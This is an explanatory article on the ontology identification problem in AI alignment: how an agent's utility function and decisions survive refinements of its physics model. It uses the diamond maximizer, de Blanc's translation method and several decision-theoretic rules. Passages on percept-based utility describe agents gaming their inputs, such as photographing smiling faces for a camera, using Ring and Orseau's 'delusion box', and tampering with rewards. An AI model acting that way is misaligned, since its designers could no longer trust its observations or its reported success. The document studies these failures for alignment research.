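# Keeping an agent's conclusions stable when its physics model gains detail

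## An agent, its physics model and its values

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a warehouse robot. To choose well, an agent needs a world model, which represents the states the world can be in and how they change, including in response to the agent's own actions. The model's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables in which it is written. Philosophers use the word "ontology" more broadly, to mean the study of what exists.

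A utility function gives each state or outcome a number that says how good it is. Suppose the model gives outcome s the probability P(s | a) if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of that action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over all outcomes s,

and the textbook agent takes whichever action makes the sum largest. The predictions P and the values U run over the same list of outcomes. This is no accident of notation. As Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out, an agent can act on a goal only if the goal uses the categories that its model uses. A program for analysing gene sequences has a goal worded in base pairs, because base pairs are what it has a model of.

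The arrangement breaks down when the physics model improves, because a better model usually has a new list of states, and a utility function written for the old list isn't defined on the new one. The problem is to decide which of the agent's judgements and choices should survive the change, and how to guarantee that they do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call this the ontology identification problem or an ontological crisis.

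### The diamond maximizer

The standard example is a machine that makes diamonds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it ran on a computer too large to physically exist. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (bonded by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal is deliberately precise and doesn't require a definition of human flourishing, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause if the program goes wrong.

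Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, follows such an agent through a scientific revolution. The agent's programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. In the model they give it, each atom is a basic token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function is a few lines of code that count the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four type-6 tokens, and it gives an exact answer for any state of the atomic model.

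The agent then runs experiments and learns that atoms have nuclei. A nucleus with six protons may hold six neutrons (carbon-12) or eight (carbon-14), and these variants, called isotopes, behave almost identically in chemistry. Further experiments point to quantum mechanics, where particles need not have definite positions and the line between bonded and unbonded atoms is less sharp than a list of neighbours. The improved model contains no type-6 tokens. The old code still runs on it, but returns zero for both a heap of soot and a mountain of diamond. Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* that the system becomes indifferent between all outcomes under its dominant hypothesis, so the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere dominates its actions.

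A line of algebra shows why. Let the agent give probability p to the new physics, where the utility function returns the same number k whatever happens, and 1 − p to the old. Then

EU(a) = p·k + (1 − p)·EU_old(a).

The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. Even if p is 0.999999, the choice depends only on the remaining one-in-a-million case. Arbital notes that such an agent behaves exactly like one that assigns the new physics zero probability.

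Restricting the agent to atomic hypotheses does not help either. The simplest atomic explanation of the quantum experiments would then be an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates a quantum world and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its behavior is hard to predict, but there is little reason to expect that it would produce diamonds.

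The common-sense answer is that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky defines it that way, allowing any number of neutrons, but he already knew about neutrons when he wrote the definition. The agent lacks a general rule for translating its old terms into a model that its programmers did not foresee. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports having no candidate formula for it. Writing the goal in terms of quantum fields would only postpone the problem, since physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

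The problem can also arise without any new physics. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, treats every program that predicts its sensor data as a hypothesis about the world. Even if one of those programs contains an accurate model of each atom in the room, there is no general method for reading the number of diamonds out of it. A realistic system would often revise its internal representations, if only to save computation. According to Arbital, these revisions would probably cause it to lose track of diamond long before it discovered anything about nuclei.

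### How the question arose, 2011–2016

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, May 2011) introduced the problem to the alignment literature and proposed a way to translate a utility function from one model to another. That October, Stuart Armstrong published a short typology of what might go wrong. According to Pärnpuu, Armstrong rated a utility function with a lot of added noise as the most dangerous case, worse than a completely scrambled one, because people would have difficulty detecting the change. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *ontological crisis*, also lists a December 2012 post in which Wei Dai applied the question to humans and their ideas of pain and selfishness.

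Most of the work that followed came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed ontology identification among their open technical problems. This is the problem of finding, inside a given world model, the ontology in which a set of goals is stated. Soares (2015) treated it more fully in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, published on 22 January 2015 according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). A blog post that July, *What’s a good ontology?* (2015), covered the more general question of when a model's answer stays the same as the number of variables changes, and which changes are neutral, beneficial or harmful. In 2016 Pärnpuu wrote that the problem still had no practical effect, because programmers found it easier to adjust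 a system's representations by hand.

An early commenter on Arbital's page argued that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point at the diamond in it. The commenter said that a system that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning method again under a new physics, and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently. The objection is fair against hand-written goals, which few people would defend, but it does less to settle the general question. A learned concept must also be applied to cases that its training never covered, and someone still has to check whether it is applied consistently before and after the model changes.

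### Refinement, coarse-graining and re-embedding

"The model changed" covers several quite different events, and a requirement that makes sense for one may be absurd for another.

*Refinement* replaces a model with one that distinguishes more states. It comes with a map f from the set of fine states F to the set of coarse states C, which sends each fine state to the coarse state it belongs to. The map must be surjective, meaning at least one fine state maps to each coarse state.

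> Coarse state: a carbon atom.
> Fine states: carbon-12, carbon-13, carbon-14; f sends all three to "carbon atom".

*Coarse-graining* is the reverse. It groups fine states and treats each group as one state, so information goes missing.

For the air in a room, a fine state specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A coarse state, such as "20 degrees", covers an enormous number of fine states.

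*Re-embedding* rewrites a model in new variables or coordinates without gaining or losing information. The map between the old and new descriptions is one-to-one, so one can translate in either direction.

> Old description: 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of the church.
> New description: 5 kilometres from the church on a bearing of about 37 degrees.

Real scientific change is messier than this. Adding neutrons to the atomic model comes close to a clean refinement, but moving to the full physics of nuclei and electrons does not, because some of the new states correspond to no old state. Deep inside a star, for instance, heat strips electrons from their nuclei, so there is no good way to say which atom is bonded to which. Soares warns that the correspondence between atoms and a quantum model may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". A surjective map defined on every fine state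 is therefore an idealisation, but it is a sensible starting point because a method that fails even in that case is unlikely to do better with star cores.

### Rankings, choices and verdicts

It also matters which conclusion is supposed to stay stable. It could be the agent's *ranking of outcomes* from worst to best, its *choice among actions*, or its *verdict on a particular case*, such as whether a given stone counts as a diamond. One of these can change while another stays the same, as a simple numerical example can show.

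Suppose a diamond maximizer with the atomic model must choose between two machines. The steady press always makes a 6-kilogram batch of diamond. The risky press makes either a 10-kilogram batch or nothing, with equal probability. At one unit of utility per kilogram, the steady press has an expected utility of 6 and the risky press 5, so the agent chooses the steady press. Now suppose the agent learns about isotopes, and its utility function then counts only carbon-12. This may be a poor rule, but nothing in the old model excluded it. Whether the agent's choice changes depends on how much carbon-14 each batch contains.

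| Stones of carbon-14 | Utility of large, medium and empty batch | Ranking | Steady press against risky press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet distinguished | 10, 6, 0 | large, medium, empty | 6 against 5 | steady |
| 0.5 kg of the medium batch | 10, 5.5, 0 | unchanged | 5.5 against 5 | steady |
| 2 kg of the medium batch | 10, 4, 0 | unchanged | 4 against 5 | risky |
| 5 kg of the large batch | 5, 6, 0 | medium, large, empty | 6 against 2.5 | steady |

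In every case, a carbon-14 stone stops counting as diamond. If only half a kilogram is affected, nothing else changes. If 2 kilograms of the medium batch no longer count, the ranking of outcomes stays the same but the agent's choice changes, because expected utility depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. If the carbon-14 is in the large batch, the ranking changes, but the agent still chooses the steady press and has even more reason to do so.

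A more detailed physics model should sometimes change the agent's choice. Suppose the new physics leaves every stone's value unchanged but shows that the risky press succeeds seven times in ten. The expected utility of that press rises to 7, so the agent should switch to it. A rule that no refinement may ever change a choice would stop the agent from using what it has learned. A reasonable rule would require the choice to stay the same only when the predictions about whatever the agent cares about stay the same.

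### Why invariance is not enough

A utility function that returns the same number for every state trivially passes every test of stability. All outcomes, and therefore all actions, remain tied when the model is refined, coarse-grained or re-embedded, so the function is invariant but useless for choosing what to do. The diamond maximizer ended up with such a function under the new physics, when its code could no longer locate any carbon.

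A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same format whatever the physics behind them turns out to be. These values survive any change of physics because they don't refer to the world outside the sensors. But as Soares argues, an agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video feed would do very well by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera.

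An agent's conclusions should therefore stay stable when its physics model gains irrelevant detail, but respond to detail that matters. Carbon-14 shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the number of neutrons doesn't affect whether something is diamond. But the definition also measures utility by the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to four others, and carbon-14 is radioactive. Half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. An agent planning for next week can ignore isotopes, but one planning for a million years should build with carbon-12, even though the definition states no preference between isotopes.

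Sometimes the agent's old rule and better predictions are enough to settle how much a new detail matters. Often they are not, as when a concept splits in two and the old values do not determine which half to keep. *What's a good ontology?* argues that how good a concept is can be a checkable fact, but only relative to a goal, and that goals are in turn relative to an ontology. If that is right, physics alone cannot determine which details do not matter. The answer depends partly on the agent's existing values, which are defined in terms of the model it is about to give up.

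## Translating a utility function along a map between models

An agent can carry its utility function U into a new model by using a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one. A new state s gets the utility U(φ(s)), so the new utility function is U∘φ. This is called the pullback of U along φ because it takes U from the old model to the new one, against the direction of φ. For example, if φ sends carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 to "carbon atom", a diamond keeps its old utility whatever isotopes it contains.

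The pullback comes with a guarantee about choices. Write P₁(s | a) for the new model's probability of state s after action a. Grouping the new states by the old state c that they map to gives

EU₁(a) = Σ P₁(s | a) · U(φ(s)) = Σ U(c) · P₁(φ(s) = c | a).

If the new model gives each old state the same probability as before, every action keeps its expected utility and the agent's choice stands, but if it revises those probabilities, the choice may change, as it did with the risky diamond press. The drawback of the pullback is that it assigns equal utility to all new states that map to the same old state. Other utility functions on the new model could fit the old values equally well while assigning different utilities to those states.

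All this assumes that the agent already has φ.

### Finding the map from the models' structure

De Blanc proposed computing φ from the two models themselves. He works with finite state models, whose states are hidden. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. A model with n states has one n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x. Column j lists the probability of each next state if the agent does x in state j. An output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ must have the same actions and sensor readings.

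He wants φ to meet three conditions:

- It depends only on the structure of the models, so the names of the states are irrelevant.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their states, φ is an isomorphism, a renaming that turns one into the other.
- If they are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

Both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other but not match perfectly. The map φ between them is therefore stochastic. It gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. The method also looks for a map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

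With a good pair of maps, the agent can use either model in place of the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, it can translate its state into the old model, predict there, and translate the result back. The matrix for these three steps is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. Similarly, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. The idea comes from bisimulation, which in its exact form requires a perfect match.

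De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the distributions p and q are the same, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps are those that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula in his paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible, so this version follows his description in words. A hill-climbing program starts from random maps and makes small changes that lower the total until no small change lowers it further.

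### A corridor with a fifth place

In the test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

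Hill-climbing found several local optima. The best result of ten runs was this φ, in which each column shows where a new place goes:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle of the new corridor has no counterpart in the old one, so φ splits it almost evenly between old places 2 and 3. The bottom row is also the translated utility function. The agent should still go to the right end, as common sense suggests.

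The match is much looser in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent steps right from new place 3 to new place 4. In the old model, it starts in place 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to place 3 or 4. Translated back to the new model, this forecast gives new place 4 a probability of only 36% and new place 5 about 50%. The error arises because the old corridor is one place too short, so a step right from old place 3 already reaches the end.

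De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is a fair description of φφ⁻¹, where old places 2 and 3 each return to themselves with probability about 0.85. (One printed entry, 0.137, must be a misprint, because it makes its column add up to 1.136 and multiplying the matrices gives 0.001.) But De Blanc's claim overstates how close φ⁻¹φ is to the identity, since the new middle place is less likely to return to itself (probability 0.276) than to end up as either one of its neighbours.

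The goal in this example is also easy to translate, because the sensor identifies the right end in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 2, the method would give new place 2 a utility of 1 and new place 3 a utility of 0.503, and it isn't obvious that those numbers are right.

In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. Another thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" while so many philosophical questions remained open. In the paper, de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

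### States that only their names tell apart

The condition that names are irrelevant creates a more basic difficulty. In a world with two rooms, A and B, suppose the agent can stay or switch, and its sensor gives the same reading in both rooms. It values being in A at 1 and being in B at 0. Swapping the names of the rooms leaves every matrix the same.

Suppose this agent's "new" model is identical to the old one. One map sends A and B to themselves, and another swaps them. Both are isomorphisms with a perfect score of zero, but the second reverses the agent's goal. The random starting point decides which one the program finds. An even mixture of the two maps would avoid the arbitrary choice, but it would give both rooms a utility of 0.5 and leave the agent with no goal.

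The same thing happens whenever a symmetry of the old model swaps two states that differ in utility. Applying the symmetry after φ and undoing it before φ⁻¹ leaves every term of the objective unchanged. Better optimisation can't help, because the matrices don't contain the information needed to tell the two states apart.

The agent needs something outside the structure of the models, such as cases that both models describe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses such cases to define a translation. Each ontology describes a case by a list of numbers, and a linear ontology translation is a linear map that turns the new description of every case into the old one. In the two-room world, one case that both models describe, and that the old model places in room A, would be enough to identify which room is which. A learning agent often has such cases in its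 memory, but de Blanc's objective doesn't use them.

### Slopes that turn into staircases

Suppose a robot's old model rounds its position along a road down to a multiple of ten metres, and its utility rises steadily with distance. A better model gives the position to the metre. If φ rounds down, every position from 30 to 39 metres has the same utility, and 40 metres has more. The robot then has no reason to walk from 31 to 38 metres but a strong reason to step from 39 to 40. Engineers call this artefact aliasing. A more natural translation would increase utility with every metre.

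A stochastic φ can soften the jumps, because each new utility is an average of old ones. If the four old places in the corridor had utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new places would get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. This is smoother than a staircase but less even than a straight line, which would give 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. But the amount of smoothing depends on how well the models predict each other, not on the agent's values. When the new model cleanly refines the old one, φ is deterministic and the staircase returns.

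### Translating more than once

Physics models change repeatedly, so the order of the changes might affect the agent's final values. Path independence is the requirement that translating values in two steps gives the same result as translating them in one. Write φ₁₀ for the map from model 1 to model 0, and so on. The condition is then

U∘φ₁₀∘φ₂₁ = U∘φ₂₀.

This holds automatically if φ₂₀ is the composition of the other two maps, but it can fail if the agent separately finds the best-matching map for each pair of models. Rounding has the same problem, even though each step picks the closest value available. Rounding 44.6 to the nearest whole number gives 45, and rounding 45 to the nearest ten gives 50 (with halves rounded up), but rounding 44.6 directly to the nearest ten gives 40.

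De Blanc's objective does not prevent this, and his own corridor provides an example. Suppose an agent that values only old place 2 adopts the five-place model, then decides that the evidence was faulty and goes back to four places. The objective treats the two models symmetrically, so φ⁻¹ is the map for the return. After the round trip, the agent values place 2 at 0.85 and place 3 at 0.14, instead of the original 1 and 0. After five round trips, the values are 0.57 and 0.40.

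A series of simplifications can have a large overall error even if the error at each step is small. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) model two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify the model by dropping the influence of one air conditioner, then simplify it again by dropping the other. For a prediction with both machines set to 100, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. Between the original model and the final one, it is 1.52, more than twice the sum. They also show that the error at each step can be arbitrarily small while the overall error is arbitrarily large.

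Rischel and Weichwald propose a different measure, under which the overall error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. In the same example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37. With a measure like this, an agent could limit how much predictive accuracy it loses over a series of translations. Its translations would still not be path-independent, since both maps in the two-room world have zero error but give different goals.

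A simpler remedy is to keep the original model and always translate directly from it. De Blanc suggests something close to this, in which the programmer specifies utilities in one ontology and the system translates them to every other candidate before anyone turns the agent on. The order of discoveries then makes no difference. But the programmer has to list the candidates in advance, and each map has to go directly from the first model to the latest, and these two are likely to match worst.

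### Utility over percepts

Other researchers have tried to avoid translation by defining utility over something that doesn't change when the physics model does. AIXI defines utility over its percepts, the inputs it receives, which include a reward signal.

Such an agent can cheat, like the one that puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed variants of AIXI with a "delusion box", which lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. Suppose an agent believes with probability p that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r (out of a maximum of 1) if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since it can deliver the maximum reward forever. Not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds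 when r is 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that agents seeking a goal defined by observations, or seeking to predict their inputs correctly, would also use the box. They argue that only an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it, because false inputs teach it nothing about the world outside.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function over the history of actions and percepts. This allows many more goals, but raises the question of how to treat histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of the future, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than one. The missing probability could be read as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of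 death.

How the agent interprets missing probability can change its choice. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but leaves half of the probability missing each time. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If missing probability means that rewards end, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. If the agent instead rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, action 2 has a value of 2 and becomes the better choice. So even with a fixed format for percepts, there can be more than one way to interpret the model.

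### Utility over variables in a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes defining utility in two steps. The agent first learns the most probable model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then searches that model for the part that matches a specification its designers wrote in advance, and computes utility from that part's state. For example, the specification could be the name, physical description and photographs of a person whose health the agent should protect.

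His worked example has an environment with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that this rule is reversed 1% of the time. The agent sees only s and v, and can overwrite both readings with values it chooses. Its specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and it earns 1 whenever it guesses that variable correctly.

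The two readings usually cycle through seven steps, which two variables can't produce because they have only four combinations. The agent therefore infers that there is a third variable, and the specification matches it. Hibbard shows that this agent will not falsify its readings. Because of the random reversals, it has to keep watching s and v to guess r well, so blinding itself would lower its expected utility. In a deterministic environment, it would no longer have this incentive to keep watching once it had learned the model.

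Matching the specification to the learned model raises the translation problem again. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and that the match may change as the agent keeps learning. If the agent in his example later discovered a second hidden variable, "the variable that is not observed" would no longer identify a single variable. His proposal solves the delusion problem in these examples, but it relies on designers to write specifications that will still work in models they haven't seen.

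*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies a further limit on this approach. An agent's beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise, so any task that designers can express through beliefs can also be expressed through the history. Beliefs may still be much more convenient for specifying the task. But an agent that learns only to predict its observations has no reason to represent something that could never affect them, even if its designers care about it.

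### Utility over computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object to maps like φ for a different reason. If every hypothesis about physics needs its own map to the ontology of the agent's values, the map becomes part of the hypothesis, and odd hypotheses become simple to state. An agent that already has a term for paperclips could take seriously the idea that a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red, even though the same idea would be extremely complicated to state in terms of quantum fields.

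Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines an agent's values over computations rather than physical states. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The bridge transform uses this belief to determine which computations the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a computation if the world's physical state depends on the computation's output. For example, when someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display is compatible only with the answer 63. The agent's loss function, which is utility with the sign reversed, depends only on which computations run and what they output. Hypotheses can therefore use different physical states without changing the kind of input the loss function takes.

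For a diamond maximizer, the designers would choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning and write a program that simulates that theory. The agent then favours worlds that run the simulation of a history with a lot of diamond. This doesn't require a computer, since ordinary matter that behaves as the theory predicts may count as running the simulation.

Kosoy and Appel prove that if the fine state can be filled in from the coarse state without running any more programs, the agent's conclusions about computations stay exactly the same. They also prove that, in general, a more detailed physical model can reveal more running computations but never makes the agent withdraw a conclusion that one is running. This is close to how a refinement should behave, since only relevant detail should change the agent's conclusions.

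The drawback of this approach is a constraint called the monotonicity principle. A more detailed model of the world might always reveal another running computation, so the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. The loss function must therefore treat additional running computations as neutral or better. This means that the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much suffering it contains. Humans can easily imagine outcomes worse than destruction. When a reader asked how the framework could model human values, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know," and listed some possibilities.

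*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform, which can conclude that a program is not running. But the new transform loses a stability property of the original, under which narrowing down the agent's beliefs never added new possibilities to the result. An agent that knows nothing about a program's output may now be certain that the program isn't running, and then conclude that it is after learning the output. The framework still lacks a theory of how such an agent would learn.

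The approach also still requires some translation. Kosoy and Appel point out that classical and quantum definitions of diamond might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and they regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They leave open what to do if the chosen theory is probabilistic. The designers no longer need a map from each new physics to the old one, but they must still choose the physics in which to define what they want. The bridge transform must then identify that physics within whatever replaces it.

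## Decision rules that give the same answer at every level of detail

An agent that has translated its values into a new model still has to combine them with probabilities to choose an action. Some ways of combining them depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities, so the agent could change its mind just because someone drew a new distinction. A partition-invariant decision rule prevents this by giving each action the same value whichever partition the agent uses to calculate it. A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as "dry" and "damp".

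### Averaging over the parts

The best-known rule with this property comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965. Jeffrey assigned values to propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. The value (or desirability) of a proposition X is the average value of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if X is true:

des(X) = Σ P(Eᵢ | X) · des(X and Eᵢ).

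Suppose a warm room is dry with probability 0.75 and damp with probability 0.25. A warm, dry room is worth 12 and a warm, damp one 4. The proposition "the room is warm" is then worth 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10.

A more detailed model might also distinguish damp rooms with mould, worth −2, from damp rooms without it, worth 8. The average value of the warm, damp rooms is still 4 if 40% of them have mould. Calculating directly from all three groups gives 0.75 × 12 + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.15 × 8 = 10, as before.

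This works in general because of how probabilities multiply. If each Eᵢ splits into finer parts Fⱼ, then

P(Eᵢ and Fⱼ | X) = P(Eᵢ | X) · P(Fⱼ | X and Eᵢ).

Adding up the fine parts of each Eᵢ gives des(X and Eᵢ), and adding up those results gives des(X). Two partitions that cut across each other, such as dry/damp and day/night, must also give the same answer, since each agrees with the partition that combines them.

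New probabilities can still change the result. For example, if half of all warm rooms turn out to be damp, a warm room is worth only 8.

### Savage's small worlds

Most economists learn a different version of decision theory, from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage separates states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from consequences, which it cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and its value is

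U(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A(s)).

Each consequence has a single utility, regardless of which act or state produced it. This causes trouble when a consequence's description leaves out something important. Suppose a tenant can heat a room with an electric radiator or with a gas heater with no flue. Each works with probability 0.9, and a cold room is worth 0. If the model contains only "warm room", worth 10, and "cold room", both heaters have an expected utility of 9. But burning gas gives off water vapour. With the radiator, a warm room is damp a quarter of the time, as before, and is still worth 10. With the gas heater, a warm room is damp three-quarters of the time and is worth only 6, so the heater's expected utility is 5.4.

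Savage called a simplified model like this a small world. In the grand world, each consequence specifies everything the agent cares about. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, points out that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only in the grand world, whereas people decide in small ones. Any agent with incomplete physics also decides in a small world. Jeffrey's formula can handle the heaters without mentioning damp, because it lets "warm room, heated by gas" and "warm room, heated by electricity" have different values. The agent still has to get those two values right, perhaps from experience of rooms heated each way.

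Savage's framework also fits badly with refinement because, to derive probabilities and utilities from preferences, it requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including combinations the agent believes could never occur. With three consequences and four states, there are 3⁴ = 81 functions. Splitting each state in two raises the number to 3⁸ = 6,561, and most of the additions may be physically impossible. Jeffrey's agent needs to rank only the propositions it considers possible.

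Jeffrey's original theory has a well-known flaw as a guide to action, since it treats an act as evidence. Buying a dehumidifier is a sign that one's home is damp, so the theory can assign a lower value to buying one, even though the purchase doesn't cause the damp. Joyce therefore keeps Jeffrey's account of value but not his account of choice. In causal decision theory, the agent replaces P(E | A) with the probability that E would happen if it did A. These numbers also obey the laws of probability, so the averaging argument still works as long as the agent uses the same causal probabilities to value the parts.

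Another difficulty is that preferences may not determine Jeffrey's probabilities and values uniquely. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who proved the framework's main theorem, showed that this happens whenever there is a limit to how good or bad things can be. Suppose a prospect has an even chance of a good outcome worth 1 or a bad outcome worth −1, so its value is 0. Bolker's equations allow another description of the same preferences, in which the good outcome has a probability of 0.75 and is still worth 1, while the bad one has a probability of 0.25 and is worth −3. The prospect is still worth 0, and all other preferences are unchanged.

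The difference matters if a new physics model supplies its own probabilities. Suppose it gives the good outcome, worth 1, a probability of 0.6. The prospect is then worth 0.2 if the bad outcome is worth −1, but −0.6 if the bad outcome is worth −3. Someone who infers an agent's utilities from its choices and puts them into the new model could reverse the agent's decision. Joyce's remedy is to constrain beliefs separately instead of expecting preferences to reveal them.

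Sometimes a small world is good enough. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which a choice that is best in the small world remains part of the best plan in the large one. Write u for the utility of the things the agent has considered and v for the utility of everything else. The total utility must have the form u + v + kuv, where k is a constant and both 1 + ku and 1 + kv are always positive. If k isn't zero, the events the agent has considered must also be statistically independent of those it hasn't. Expected total utility is then

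E[v] + (1 + k·E[v]) · E[u],

so an action that raises E[u] also raises the total.

Independence is essential here. Let k be 1, and compare an even chance of 1 or 0 with a sure 0.45. Suppose the agent has overlooked a factor that is also worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the factor is independent of the gamble, the gamble has a total value of 1.25 and the sure option 1.175. If the factor is worth 1 exactly when the gamble pays nothing, the gamble's total value falls to 1, and the agent should have chosen the sure option. The agent would need a better model to check these conditions, because they concern things it has not thought of.

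### Counting every state equally

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities might give every state the same weight. Suppose one option pays 10 in one state and 0 in the other, while an alternative always pays 4. The risky option averages 5, so the agent chooses it. If a new model splits the zero state in two, that average falls to 3⅓ and the agent chooses the sure 4 instead. The split reverses the decision even though neither option's payoff differs between the two new states.

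Giving up equal weighting doesn't solve the problem for agents without probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can ignore such splits and also satisfy four other plausible conditions. His proof uses three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
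| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, A gives 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while B gives the reverse. With no reason to think either state more likely, the agent should be indifferent between them. If splitting state 2 into 2a and 2b makes no difference, the agent is still indifferent afterwards, and adding option C shouldn't change that. C is B with the payoffs in states 1 and 2b swapped, so the agent should also be indifferent between B and C. The agent is therefore indifferent between A and C. But C is never worse than A and is better in state 2a, so the agent should prefer C.

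Some rules ignore splits but have other problems. The maximin rule ranks options by their worst outcome, which stays the same however many states it occurs in. It therefore treats A and C as equally good. Gustafsson concludes that sensitivity to splitting is a problem for every plausible rule of this kind, so it isn't a reason to reject equal weighting in particular. He considers counting two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but notes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

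An agent that already has probabilities can avoid the reversal by dividing a state's old probability among its new parts. In the first example, the state worth 10 keeps its probability of ½ and the two states worth 0 get ¼ each, so the risky option is still worth 5. But if the agent always divides probability evenly, the result depends on the order of its discoveries. With three states X, Y and Z, an agent that first separates X from the other two ends up with ½ for X and ¼ each for Y and Z. An agent that first separates Z ends up with ½ for Z and ¼ each for X and Y. The two agents now have the same model but different probabilities. This is another failure of path independence, and it arises even if the utility function needs no translation.

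### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

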